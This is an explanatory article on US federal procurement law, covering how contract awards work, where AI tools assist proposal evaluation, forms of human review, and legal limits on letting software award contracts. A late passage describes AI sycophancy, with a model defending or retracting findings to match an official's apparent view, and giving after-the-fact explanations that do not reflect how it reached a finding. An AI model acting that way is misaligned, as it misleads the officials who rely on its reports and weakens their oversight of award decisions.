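# Human review points and limits on AI authority in federal procurement decisions

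## How federal contracts are awarded and where AI is used

The United States government is the largest buyer of goods and services in the world, and most of its agencies buy under one rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). For larger purchases, the FAR generally requires a competition. Companies submit written proposals, government staff assess them against criteria announced in advance, and a named official chooses the winner and records the reasons. Government staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the reading and assessment. Software can check a proposal for missing forms, condense several hundred pages into a few, or draft an evaluator's opinion.

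No acquisition rule covers the use of AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (27 October 2026). The FAR Council is the group of agencies that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Until it acts, officials who rely on AI must follow award rules that predate the tools, along with general government AI policy.

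### Which purchases get a full competition

Two dollar thresholds determine how much process a federal purchase needs. Below the micro-purchase threshold, now $15,000, an employee can usually buy the item directly with a government purchase card. Below the simplified acquisition threshold, now $350,000, an agency can use the simpler procedures in FAR Part 13. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised them from $10,000 and $250,000, effective 1 October 2025. Both thresholds are higher for contingency operations and for defence against certain attacks, where the micro-purchase threshold rises to $25,000 or $40,000 depending on the circumstances.

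Negotiated competitions above $350,000 mainly follow FAR Part 15, which involves evaluation boards, ratings and written decisions. Much spending above that threshold bypasses Part 15, though. Under the rewritten rules for commercial products and services, agencies can use simplified procedures for purchases up to $9 million, or $15 million in emergencies, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation*. These purchases don't require an evaluation plan or scoring, so an AI error in one would leave less of a record than an error in a Part 15 award.

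### One contract from solicitation to debriefing

Suppose an agency wants several years of cybersecurity services for about $20 million, too much for any of the simplified routes. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026), the agency head is responsible for the selection. The contracting officer, who holds a written warrant to sign contracts up to a stated limit, chooses the winner as the source selection authority unless the agency head appoints someone else to that role.

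Well before proposals arrive, the source selection authority sets up an evaluation board with contracting, legal, technical and other expertise, approves the selection strategy, and makes sure that the parts of the solicitation are consistent with each other. The solicitation lists the factors on which the agency will judge offerors, the companies that submit proposals. Quality is always a factor, price almost always is, and past performance normally is in competitions above the simplified acquisition threshold. The solicitation must also state whether all the non-price factors together count for significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. The agency does not have to disclose its rating method.

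After proposals arrive, the contracting officer controls all exchanges with the offerors. The evaluation board assesses each proposal only against the factors stated in the solicitation and records its strengths, weaknesses, risks, and deficiencies (material failures to meet a requirement) in the contract file. The contracting officer documents the price evaluation, which for a fixed-price contract may involve little more than comparing the offers. The source selection authority decides how relevant each offeror's earlier contracts are. A company with no track record is rated neither favorably nor unfavorably on past performance.

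The board then turns its findings into ratings. An agency may use colours, adjectives, numerical weights or a rank order, but if it plans to weigh quality against price, it must support the ranking with a written narrative.

At this point the agency can award the contract immediately if the solicitation said it might. Otherwise the contracting officer narrows the field to a "competitive range" and tells each remaining offeror about the deficiencies and significant weaknesses in its proposal so that it can revise it. *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15* (Edwards, 2025) quotes Department of Defense procedures under which the evaluation board drafts these notices and the contracting officer and legal counsel review them. The exchange is a useful check on AI because an offeror told about a weakness that does not exist can point to the page that disproves it. It does not catch missed strengths,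 because offerors receive no notice when a strength goes unrecorded.

Suppose two offerors remain, one with the better technical rating at $21 million and the other at $18.5 million. In this tradeoff, the source selection authority has to decide whether the higher-rated proposal is worth another $2.5 million. The official may use reports that others prepared, but the decision must represent the official's independent judgment. The written decision gives the reasons, including what the government gets for the extra money, but does not have to quantify the tradeoff.

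The contracting officer then awards the contract. A losing offeror can ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains the evaluation. An offeror that is still unconvinced can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the award. It may have to do so without having read the decision itself, and Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) points out that a debriefing may not provide a copy. The FAR Council has proposed giving a redacted copy to companies that protest to the agency, where independent review of the protest is available.

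### Two versions of the rules at once

The steps above follow the codified FAR, but most agencies are working from a different text. In April 2025, Executive Order 14275 directed the FAR Council to reduce the regulation to provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The Council posted model text part by part, and agencies adopted it through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the codified rules. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, Koses (2025) told General Services Administration (GSA) staff to follow the new Part 15 instead of the codified version, starting on 3 November 2025. The Department of Commerce (2025) set 15 January 2026 as the effective date for its own deviation text, which lasts until the department rescinds it or it is incorporated into the FAR.

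Permanent rules are following more slowly. On 23 June 2026 the Council issued four proposed rules, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) described as the first of three releases. GovExec (2026) listed parts on definitions, competition requirements and protests, among others, but not Part 15. Part 15 was included in the second release on 18 September, which covered 16 parts and set a comment deadline of 19 October. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reported that eight of 12 planned rulemakings had begun as of 25 September. The Council had given no date for final rules, though Wiley took the short comment period as a sign that it was in a hurry.

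Citations can be misread in the meantime because the two versions use the same section numbers for different subjects. In Edwards's side-by-side comparison of the tables of contents, the rule on the selection decision is at 15.308 in the codified text and 15.205 in the overhauled one. Proposal evaluation has moved from 15.305 to 15.202, and 15.305 in the overhauled text covers estimating systems.

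Some of the changes go beyond numbering. The old competitive range consisted of the most highly rated proposals. The new one, in the summary that Koses gives, consists of those that the contracting officer considers best suited for further negotiation, which leaves more to the officer and less to the ratings. The overhaul also adds two ways of choosing a winner:

- An agency can award to the offeror with the highest technical rating, as long as the price is fair and reasonable. There is then no tradeoff between quality and price, so a mistaken technical rating can pick the winner by itself.
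- An agency can run the competition in phases and cut the field at each one. An error in the first phase can remove an offeror before it has submitted a full proposal.

Neither approach has anything to do with AI on its face. Both make it matter more who, or what, drafted the early assessments.

### AI tasks in rising order of discretion

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far agencies have gone in using AI. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (June 2026) warned contractors that evaluators may be using generative AI to summarise proposals, assess compliance, identify strengths and weaknesses and draft technical findings, and that many solicitations do not mention it. *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, objects to the use of generative tools to highlight potential strengths, so agencies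 are using, or at least planning to use, AI for more than paperwork.

The table places the main tasks on the award timeline, starting with the one that leaves the least to judgment.

| AI task | Where it falls in the award | What a person must do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing forms | Receipt of proposals | Look for the form |
| Checking compliance with the solicitation | Receipt and first reading | Compare the relevant passage with the requirement |
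| Summarising proposals | Before the board writes findings | Read the proposal, because an omission leaves no mark on the summary |
| Proposing strengths and weaknesses | Findings | Confirm each one, judge whether it matters, and search for any the tool missed |
| Drafting ratings | Ratings | Work from the findings to a rating afresh |
| Recommending a winner | Tradeoff and decision | Redo the comparison |

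The technology tends to change from one stage of a procurement to the next. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* distinguishes among rules-based software that counts pages and looks for attachments, machine-learning models that sort text into categories, and generative systems that write summaries and recommend findings. Rules-based software is the easiest to explain and defend because anyone can inspect the rule it applied.

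The article lists summarising, along with document organisation, among the lower-risk uses, but its own hypothetical case gives reason to doubt that. An agency receives twenty proposals of several hundred pages each and uses an AI tool to produce short summaries by evaluation factor. The evaluators still read the proposals and assign the ratings. A losing offeror then argues that the summaries left out technical advantages described deep in its proposal, and the evaluators struggle to explain why the tool prioritised some passages over others. Summarising involves judging what matters, and a tired evaluator with 6,000 pages to read will be tempted to accept the tool's judgment. Summarising probably belongs with the evaluative tasks whenever evaluators rely on the summary more than on the proposal.

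### Why a late error is harder to see

Two people checking a file for a missing form will agree on whether it is there, but they may reasonably disagree about whether something is a weakness. Edwards complains that the regulation still defines a weakness by the word "flaw", which he thinks could mean almost anything in context. If an evaluator disagrees with an AI-drafted weakness, the tool may have made a mistake, or both assessments may be reasonable, and the evaluator has no correct answer to check against.

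Each step of the award also condenses the one before. Suppose a tool drafts a dozen findings on the $21 million offeror but misses one strength, a monitoring system described on page 240. As a result, the draft rating is "good" when it should have been "outstanding", and the draft recommendation reasonably treats the proposal as not worth an extra $2.5 million. The recommendation the source selection authority reads is consistent with the ratings, and the ratings are consistent with the findings. The omission can be found only by checking the proposal, and the official may have no reason to open it at page 240. Since the written decision need not quantify the tradeoff, there may also be no calculation to check.

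Tillipman, writing on the blog *Notice & Comment*, argues that AI systems labeled "advisory" can still shape the analysis on which an award rests. Tillipman also expects that such systems might soon drive proposal evaluation even when nobody in government can reconstruct why the winner won. Agencies could avoid that outcome by keeping better records. But advisory systems can already shape the analysis for any award in which the official works from a series of drafts.

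Mistakes in the early tasks can still do harm. An offeror could be eliminated if AI wrongly reports a missing certification and nobody opens the file. But opening the file takes a minute, while properly checking a recommended winner could take days.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

The term "human in the loop" can refer to three quite different arrangements, and people often apply it to an AI system without saying what the human does.

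Under strict human review, a person must approve each AI output before it has any effect. For example, an evaluator must accept, change or reject every AI-drafted weakness before it can enter the record. This arrangement is the most protective in principle, but it also takes the most evaluator time. Twenty proposals with thirty draft findings each would require 600 separate decisions, and the protection depends on the evaluator still giving real attention to the last hundred.

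A person can instead monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, which is often called "human on the loop". The tool might sort incoming proposals and flag compliance problems by itself while a contracting officer watches the results. Outputs take effect unless the officer stops them, so the officer has to notice problems in time. That is realistic for compliance flags if no offeror is excluded until the officer has looked at the file. It is much less realistic for a summary, because the officer would have to notice what the summary left out.

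A person can also review an AI tool's work after award, perhaps by rereading a sample of last quarter's evaluations against the original proposals. If the review shows that the tool regularly misses a certain kind of strength, the agency can fix the tool or stop using it. But the review does little for an offeror who has already lost. The agency can correct an evaluation fairly easily before award, but afterward it may have to reopen the competition while the winner is already at work.

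A single award can combine all three. The source selection rules in the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation assign several decisions to named officials, including the relevance of past performance and the competitive range. The rules expressly call for independent judgment only in the final selection, and even there the source selection authority may use analyses prepared by others. They do not require anyone to approve each AI-drafted summary, finding or rating that supports the selection. George Mason University recommends that evaluators assess AI outputs independently and that agencies record which ones they accepted and rejected. People would then approve individual findings, but agencies are not currently required to follow this recommendation.

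## Which decisions only a government official may make

The law is clearer about who may sign a federal contract than about who, or what, may choose the winner. One set of rules authorizes named people to sign, through documents called warrants. A second set reserves for government staff any task so closely tied to the public interest that it counts as an "inherently governmental function". Neither mentions software, so whether they stop an agency from letting AI award a contract depends on how far rules about people apply to tools.

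### The contracting officer's warrant

Only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government, and they can bind it only within the authority they have been given. The agency head, or someone the head designates, appoints them in writing with a certificate called a warrant, a standard form that states any special limits on their authority. An officer with a $5 million limit could not sign the $20 million cybersecurity contract described earlier, even if the evaluation behind it was sound.

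These rules are at 1.601 to 1.603 in the codified FAR and at 1.401 to 1.403 in the overhauled one. A redline comparison of the two by the law firm Crowell shows that appointing officials no longer have to consider a candidate's "judgment, character, and reputation", among other qualities, though government-wide training standards still apply. The new text is still written for human officers, whose appointments can end because they change jobs, leave the government or perform badly. For micro-purchases, agency heads should give buying authority, again in writing, to "individuals who are employees" or members of the armed forces.

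If a government representative makes a deal without authority, the deal does not bind the government, and a seller who ships goods under it may never be paid. An official with contracting authority can ratify the deal later, but only if the government has benefited from it, the price is fair and reasonable, and funds were available when it was made, among other conditions. Agencies cannot delegate the power to ratify below the chief of the contracting office.

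### Inherently governmental and closely associated functions

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act) defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This covers work that requires discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making the government's decisions, such as binding the United States "to take or not to take some action by contract". It does not normally cover giving officials information, advice or recommendations. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of the Office of Management and Budget that sets purchasing policy, built on the Act's definition in Policy Letter 11-01 (2011).

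FAR subpart 7.5 applies the idea to purchasing. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text for Part 7 states that "Contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions". Its examples of these functions include "Awarding contracts", voting on a source selection board, and approving evaluation criteria.

Policy Letter 11-01 also describes functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones. Contractors may perform these, but the work "may approach being in that category" because it could intrude on an official's own job. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy divides source selection this way:

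| Inherently governmental | Closely associated |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether offered prices are reasonable | Drafting the price negotiation memorandum |
| Voting on a source selection board | Advising the board, or sitting on an evaluation board without a vote |
| Awarding the contract | Preparing the technical evaluation and its documentation |

Putting documents in the contract file belongs in neither column. Preparing the technical evaluation belongs in the right-hand column only if the government has enough time and knowledge to assess the alternatives independently and make its own decision.

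Most of what agencies might ask AI to do in an evaluation, such as summarising proposals and drafting findings or ratings, would be closely associated work if a contractor did it. Recommending a winner would normally count as advice. The left-hand column applies only when no official makes the decision or an official makes it in name only.

The FAR's list of borderline tasks, at 7.503(d), is slightly looser than the policy letter's. It includes help with technical evaluation and contractors serving as voting members of a source evaluation board, while the policy letter mentions only nonvoting members. The overhauled section describes tasks that may "cross the line" depending on how the contractor or the government handles them, and it does not use the phrase "closely associated."

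The rewrite has left most of this in place. Subpart 7.5 keeps its number, and GSA (2025) listed Policy Letter 11-01 among the requirements that the new Part 7 retains. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's correction to *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2012) made clear that the letter also covers defence agencies. But Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), another law firm redline, shows that the overhaul deleted section 7.105, which required written acquisition plans to address inherently governmental functions. The requesting office must still give the contracting officer a written determination that a proposed service contract includes no such functions.

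According to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the rules proposed in June would move this subject from Part 7 to Part 37, which covers service contracts.

### The argument that these rules bar AI from awarding contracts

The argument has four premises:

1. Awarding a contract is an inherently governmental function.
2. Only federal employees may perform such functions, which rules out software as well as contractors.
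3. An AI tool is not a federal employee.
4. If a tool picks the winner and issues the contract without an official deciding, the tool has performed the function.

It follows that an AI tool may not award a contract.

The FAR explicitly lists awarding contracts as an inherently governmental function, and nobody is likely to argue that software is an employee. Whether the tool "performed" the award is more debatable. An agency could argue that the contracting officer made the award with the tool's help, much as an officer might use a spreadsheet to rank prices. That argument is strong if the officer fixed the outcome by choosing the formula, but weak if the officer could neither have predicted the result nor explained it afterwards.

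The claim that the rules exclude software is the argument's weak point. Subpart 7.5 exists to stop contractors from performing inherently governmental functions, and it applies to contracts for services. Wiley quotes the FAR Council's explanation that the proposed move to Part 37 "creates a logical home for this service-specific requirement". The remedies also fit contractors. If an agency has lost control of such work, the policy letter directs it to strengthen oversight or bring the work in-house, but work is already in-house when agency employees run a tool on agency computers.

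The FAR's silence on software also helps an agency that wants to automate. Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* notes that the overhauled text lets acquisition staff assume they can use a practice if it serves the government's interests, the FAR does not address it, and no law prohibits it. The old text allowed much the same.

The best argument that these rules already cover AI tools is based on the rules' purpose. Policy Letter 11-01 aims to ensure that government action results from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials", who answer to the President and are subject to laws on their conduct. An AI tool is no more accountable in that sense than a contractor is, and arguably less. That is a good reason for the FAR Council to extend the rules to software, but it does not show that a ban on using contracts for certain functions already covers a program that an agency built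 for itself.

Three other legal routes might reach the same result without that premise.

### When the tool is a contractor's service

Agencies will often buy AI tools from companies, and subpart 7.5 covers all contracts for services. If a vendor hosts an evaluation tool, adjusts it for each competition and returns findings, the arrangement looks much like hiring a consultant. In that case, the vendor could not award the contract or vote on the source selection board. In its written determination, the agency would have to consider how far the vendor's work restricts officials' discretion.

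A stricter limit comes from 41 U.S.C. § 1709, under which an agency may pay an outside "individual" to "conduct evaluations or analyses of any aspect of a proposal" only if trained federal personnel are not readily available. The codified FAR applies this restriction to "contractors", which plainly includes software companies, even though a company is not an "individual" in the ordinary sense. An agency that buys proposal evaluation as a service may therefore need to determine in writing that it cannot find qualified federal staff, which would be hard to justify if a qualified evaluation board is already at work.

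The law on service contracts restricts only some uses of AI in evaluation, and for reasons that have little to do with AI. A licence for software that agency employees operate themselves looks more like a product than a service, and a tool the agency built involves no vendor. The same model could produce the same findings whether a vendor hosted it, the agency licensed it or the agency built it, but only the hosted version would clearly raise a problem under these rules.

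### Why software cannot hold a warrant

The warrant rules apply no matter who owns the tool. Only a contracting officer may sign contracts, so an agency that wanted software to award them on its own authority would have to appoint the software as a contracting officer, and the rules on training, employment and performance make no sense for software.

Under a FAR convention, "Each authority is delegable unless specifically stated otherwise," but a contracting officer cannot create another contracting officer by delegating the authority to sign. That authority comes from an appointing official through a written certificate. Another convention makes the contracting officer responsible for any action the FAR directs unless it specifies someone else, so assigning a step to software does not shift responsibility for it.

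The warrant is the strongest barrier to an AI awarding a contract, but it is narrow. It governs who can commit the government much more than how that person decides. The warrant itself does not require a contracting officer to read an AI's 40-page recommendation before signing the award.

### Delegating an agency's power

A federal agency can normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress intended otherwise, but it can delegate them to outsiders only with affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held this in the leading case, *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of local telephone networks established companies had to share with competitors. The court struck down the FCC's decision to leave some of those determinations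 to state regulators.

The court worried that when an outsider makes a decision, the public has more trouble telling who is accountable, and the outsider might not share the agency's aims. Agencies may still ask outsiders for facts and advice, but they cannot approve outsiders' decisions without reviewing them.

Software is not a subordinate whom the agency can appoint, question and discipline, and it is not obviously an outsider either, although the company that trains and updates it is. If an official wrote the rule that the software applies, the official has arguably decided in advance and delegated nothing. But if a vendor's model weighs quality against price in a way that the agency neither set nor understands, the agency has given up a decision, even though no person at the vendor made it. The accountability concern applies fully in that case, and a court would probably find it persuasive.

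In response, an agency would cite *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Supreme Court allowed the FCC to rely on a private company's financial projections for a telecommunications subsidy programme because the company only advised the FCC, which kept the final decision. That ruling supports allowing AI recommendations that an official can reject. But neither case involved software, so both apply only by analogy.

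### Automatic orders, automatic exclusions and unread recommendations

Suppose a system orders a $900 pump seal whenever stock runs low. It picks the cheapest approved supplier, up to a price ceiling that a contracting officer set. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the military, already makes some awards automatically. Under the policy letter's test, discretion that commits the government to one of several courses of action is inherently governmental unless existing guidance already sets the range of acceptable decisions and subjects them to meaningful oversight. Here the officer has set the range, so little discretion remains. The FAR also lets agencies authorise contractors to acquire supplies within specified price ranges, but that exception qualifies the entry on deciding what to buy, not the separate entry on awarding contracts, and it does not cover services.

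The pump seal order is therefore probably lawful, as long as a contracting officer adopted the rule and the order falls within that officer's warrant. *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* says the overhauled FAR expressly allows digital signatures, but that does not settle whether software may apply one on an officer's behalf. If the system paid more than the ceiling, no one with authority would have agreed to the price, and the seller might need a ratification. The justification would also fail if the agency replaced the rule with a model that weighed price against reliability itself, because the officer would no longer have decided in advance what counts as an acceptable order.

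Excluding an offeror for a missing form looks even more routine. It doesn't involve signing a contract, so the warrant is not directly at issue. The FAR's list of inherently governmental functions covers "selecting or not selecting" people for federal jobs, but its procurement entries mention only awarding contracts, not rejecting offerors. The policy letter also lets contractors screen job applicants' résumés under agency guidelines. By analogy, software could reject a proposal if the solicitation made the form mandatory and allowed no exceptions.

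For many missing forms, a contracting officer may be able to ask for the form, find the same information elsewhere in the proposal or treat the omission as minor. Automatic exclusion takes those choices away, though the officer remains responsible for treating offerors fairly and impartially. The safer reading is that software may flag the omission, but the officer must decide whether to exclude the proposal whenever the rules allow any alternative.

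In the reverse case, an official signs every recommendation without reading it. The contract is probably binding because a person with the right authority signed it. But Policy Letter 11-01 treats a contractor's role as improper if its work product is "so close to a final agency product" that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. The power to override is not enough if the official lacks the time or expertise to use it. The letter tells agencies to consider whether time constraints limit their control, and to keep enough trained staff to evaluate the contractor's work independently. An official who approves fifty recommendations in an afternoon would fail that test if a contractor had written them. The test applies only by analogy if the agency's own software generated them.

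### Settled limits and inferences

| Limit | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Only a contracting officer may sign a contract, apart from micro-purchases by authorised staff | Settled by the FAR |
| A contractor may not award a contract or vote on a source selection board | Settled by the FAR and Policy Letter 11-01 |
| Software may not hold a warrant | Inference, but a very strong one, because the appointment rules fit only people |
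| Agency-run software may not choose a winner by its own weighing of quality and price | Inference from the purpose of the rules and from delegation cases |
| A vendor's AI evaluation service requires a finding that federal staff are unavailable | Uncertain, and dependent on whether the purchase counts as a service |
| An official may not sign AI recommendations unread | Policy where a contractor's work pre-empts the decision, inference under these rules for agency-run software |

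The firmest limits all concern who has formal authority to commit the government. The rules on what may influence the official's choice are weaker and mostly about contractors. An agency could comply with every warrant requirement and still, in effect, let an AI tool pick every winner. The main safeguard against that is the FAR's requirement that the source selection decision represent the official's independent judgment, which applies whether the recommendation came from a consultant, a colleague or a program.

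## What counts as an official's independent judgment

The source selection rules require independent judgment but don't define it. Under section 15.308 of the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, the source selection authority must compare the proposals against every criterion in the solicitation. The official may use other people's reports, but must document the reasons for any business judgments and tradeoffs "made or relied on".

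The words "relied on" cover judgments that an official takes from an AI tool. If an official accepts a tool's assessment that a staffing problem outweighs a technical advantage, the documentation has to include the reasons for that assessment. A rating copied from a tool without reasons would not be enough.

### The wording after the overhaul

The rule is at 15.205 in the overhauled text. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk*, a markup of the old text against the new, shows that the requirement of "independent judgement" remains and now comes first. The official must still compare the proposals against all the criteria and document the decision.

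The overhaul appears to drop the clause that lets officials use other people's reports, but this probably changes little. The new 15.201 still directs the source selection authority to set up an evaluation team and consider the recommendations of any advisory boards, which would be pointless if the official could not use their work. Because the FAR generally lets staff use a practice that no rule addresses or forbids, a protester would also seem to have a weak argument that officials have lost their express permission to rely on anyone else's analysis, including a tool's.

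The permanent rule could still change the wording. *You Said, We Did*, the FAR Council's explanation of how public comments shaped the proposed rules, gives two examples from Part 15, neither of which affects the selection decision. One allows more freedom to accept late proposals, and the other defines terms such as "competitive range".

### Why courts look for a "rational connection"

A losing offeror can challenge an award at the Court of Federal Claims. By statute, that court reviews awards under the standard in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies act. Under the APA, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious".

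The leading case on what that means is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Under that ruling, an agency must give a satisfactory explanation for its action, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

In the cybersecurity competition described earlier, the facts found are the strengths and weaknesses of the $21 million and $18.5 million proposals. The choice is whether to pay the extra $2.5 million. The connection is the explanation of why the differences between the proposals are or are not worth that much. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* explains that the court looks in the agency's record for how the agency weighed technical merit against price, why the winner offered the best value, and how the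 evaluation followed the solicitation. The court does not ask whether it would have picked the same company.

An official can exercise independent judgment and still fail this kind of review by getting the facts wrong. GAO, which hears protests but is not a court, upheld a protest on that ground in *B-260945.4* (1995). The official had mistakenly believed that the winner offered "value added strengths" that the protester did not. An AI summary that leaves out one offeror's monitoring system could cause the same mistake, and thinking carefully about the tradeoff would not correct it.

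Conversely, a report might connect the facts to the choice sensibly even though the official who signed it contributed nothing. That award could pass a test of its logic and still violate 15.308.

### How much an official may borrow

Tillipman cites three Court of Federal Claims rulings that show what counts as independent judgment. Under *Serco v. United States* (2008), an agency must do more than "parrot back" the proposals' strengths and weaknesses. A list of strengths can be accurate without giving any reason to prefer one company's strengths to another's.

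*Information Sciences v. United States* (2007) lets an official adopt an evaluation team's analysis as long as the decision also contains an independent analysis or rationale. In 2006, in the same dispute, the Court of Federal Claims held that GSA had violated 15.308 because the source selection authority had neither exercised independent judgment nor documented it (recounted in Court of Federal Claims, 2008).

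Under *ATSC Aviation v. United States* (2019), the official "does not need to duplicate the extensive analysis" of the evaluation board or write down every detail behind the decision. Together, the rulings let officials borrow facts, findings and probably a good deal of the wording, but officials must add their own comparison and the reason it favours one offeror.

Officials may not have to write the decision themselves. In *Peraton* (2022), the Social Security Administration was choosing between two companies for an information technology services order. PubKGroup's *CO Delegated Much of the Source Selection Work* reports that a contract specialist did most of the work on the award summary. GAO still accepted the decision as the contracting officer's own because she had directed and supervised that work.

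An agency defending AI drafts would naturally cite *Peraton* to argue that if a specialist can write the summary, a program can too. The comparison is fair as long as the official directs the work, for example by deciding which differences between the proposals matter and sending back a draft that misjudges them. An official who only uploads the proposals, asks for a recommendation and signs the result has done very little to supervise the drafting.

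Officials can also overrule their evaluators. In a GAO decision excerpted by Wifcon, a website that collects protest rulings, CWT complained that the contracting officer had substantially downgraded its technical evaluation. GAO found the decision reasoned and well documented, and held that evaluators' ratings do not bind selection officials. Under another decision on Wifcon, officials who disagree with their evaluators must be reasonable, follow the solicitation and document their judgment. That case involved an order under FAR subpart 8.4, which covers government-wide supply schedules, so the expectation extends beyond Part 15.

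An official is therefore free to reject an AI tool's rating, but a losing offeror can then base a protest on the two conflicting assessments in the file, as CWT tried to do. Accepting the rating avoids that conflict, so even an official who doubts a polished draft has some reason not to change it.

### The official who adopts a fifty-page AI report

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, imagines an understaffed source selection authority on a tight deadline. An AI assistant processes the proposals, rates them, drafts the narratives and recommends a winner. The official reads its fifty-page report, sees no apparent errors, and adopts it as both the agency's evaluation and its selection decision.

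This official has done more than sign an unread recommendation. Tillipman nevertheless thinks the award is in serious danger, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. *State Farm* and 15.308 require the agency to explain how it applied the solicitation's criteria and why they support the award.
2. In this case the tool did the weighing, and the official does not know how.
3. The official can repeat the tool's ratings but cannot give the judgments behind them, and the vendor may control the information that would help.
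4. The record therefore contains conclusions but no tradeoff that anyone in government carried out.
5. If a losing offeror sues, the agency has to construct the reasoning afterwards to defend a result that none of its staff ever understood.

She accepts that the official could avoid the problem by documenting the tradeoff independently and tying it to the criteria, but she doubts that officials under time pressure will do so.

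The fourth step is the most open to challenge. Suppose the fifty pages soundly compare the proposals, with page references, and explain why the better one is not worth another $2.5 million. The official may not know how the tool produced that comparison, but a judge could read it and find a rational connection between the facts and the decision. Courts rarely question officials about their thought processes, so a persuasive report might well pass review regardless of whether a person or the tool wrote it.

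Tillipman partly anticipates this in describing a "documentation paradox". AI tools are good at producing the narratives, comparison tables and ratings that procurement law requires, so the record can grow longer while containing less human judgment. When people wrote these documents themselves, a detailed comparison was decent evidence that someone had compared the proposals. An AI-drafted comparison is much weaker evidence of this. Courts therefore have good reason to examine such records more closely, though they may not do so.

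Her remedy is not a ban on AI. She proposes four conditions for a tool's outputs:

- They give their reasons in a form that people can read.
- They follow the solicitation's evaluation criteria.
- They link each conclusion to the content of the proposal.
- Evaluators can question, revise, add to or reject them, in a way that reflects independent judgment "rather than cosmetic editing".

An agency can check the first three by reading a sample of outputs. The last depends on whether the evaluators have time to do it.

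### When the vendor holds the explanation

Vendors' licences often limit what agencies can learn about how a tool reached a conclusion. Tillipman notes that commercial agreements commonly restrict access to training data, model documentation and internal logs. She uses legal scholar Cary Coglianese's term "nested opacity" to describe how contract terms hide what was already technically hard to understand.

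Agencies could negotiate for more access, but she finds they rarely do. Executive Order 14271 directs them to buy commercial products and services wherever practicable, and GSA has made government-wide deals with leading AI companies at prices well below market, on largely standard commercial terms. Agencies that accept such deals are not well placed to ask for the logs.

Another post on Notice & Comment, about AI in rulemaking, also blames the FAR's commercial buying rules. It argues that agencies and courts need, at a minimum, information on how a model was trained, so that they can assess whether it was exposed to improper factors. For contract awards, it would probably be more useful to have the agency's instructions to the tool, the version of the tool it used and the passages the tool received. A full description of a large model's training data would not explain to an evaluator why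 the model criticised one offeror's staffing plan. Tillipman asks for something closer to this, namely enough information to understand how the tool applies the criteria and a practical ability to override it.

Standard contract terms could secure some of these rights. GSA's terms for contracts involving large language models were still in draft on 3 August 2026, when EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations commented on them. They welcomed the draft's new safeguards for government data but called on GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements.

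### Questioning an evaluator and questioning a model

Source selection authorities have never reconstructed all of their evaluation boards' reasoning. *ATSC Aviation* does not require them to, and Tillipman agrees that *State Farm* does not call for a record of every mental step. If an official may read a board's report and adopt its analysis, it is not obvious why an AI report of the same quality should be treated differently.

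She replies that officials can question people. They can ask an evaluator to clarify an ambiguous finding or reconsider one that does not fit the criteria, and the evaluator can defend the finding if someone protests. But an agency may have neither the legal right nor the technical ability to examine how a proprietary tool weighed a proposal.

That reply is weaker than it used to be, because officials can now question a model too. They can ask why it labeled something a weakness, request page numbers, raise the offeror's likely counterargument and ask it to reconsider, and it will usually answer fluently.

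When an official asks a model about a finding it drafted earlier, the model generates a new explanation from the text it is given. That explanation may be a good argument for the finding without describing what produced it. If the vendor has updated the tool in the meantime, a different model may be answering. Burr & Forman also warns of sycophancy, the tendency of generative AI to tell users what they want to hear. The model may defend the finding if the official sounds satisfied and retract it if the official sounds doubtful, even though the proposal hasn't changed.

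People also misremember their reasons and make them sound neater than they were, so the difference between their explanations and an AI's is partly one of degree. But an evaluator may have notes from the time and has to defend the explanation under their own name.

If an official wants to know whether a weakness is justified, the model's answer can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the finding arose. Suppose the answer cites page 143, and the official reads the page and agrees. The official now has their own reason for the finding, and *State Farm* requires the agency to give its reasons.

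George Mason University expects losing companies to ask whether the AI tool treated everyone alike. Asking the tool would not help much, so staff would have to compare its findings across proposals, or run the same version again and see whether it flags the same problem in each. A human board cannot repeat its evaluation this way, which gives AI an advantage, but only if the agency kept the version and its settings. George Mason University suggests that vendors offer version control and detailed logs for this market. Even with the same version and settings, generative tools can give different answers to the same request.

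Evaluators who lacked their own reasons for a score would have the most trouble after a lost lawsuit. In a case over whether Wackenhut or a rival offered NASA the best value, the Court of Federal Claims ordered the evaluation board to give its reasons for the final ratings, the point scores and any increases in them. The court also required NASA to appoint a new source selection authority to write a new, detailed decision. A board that had worked out its own scores could at least try to comply, but one that had accepted a model's scores would have to evaluate the proposals again because it would have no original reasons to report.

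Tillipman's reply still works against scores and weightings that nobody in the agency can trace, but it is much weaker against an AI-drafted finding that an evaluator has checked against the proposal and can defend without the tool.

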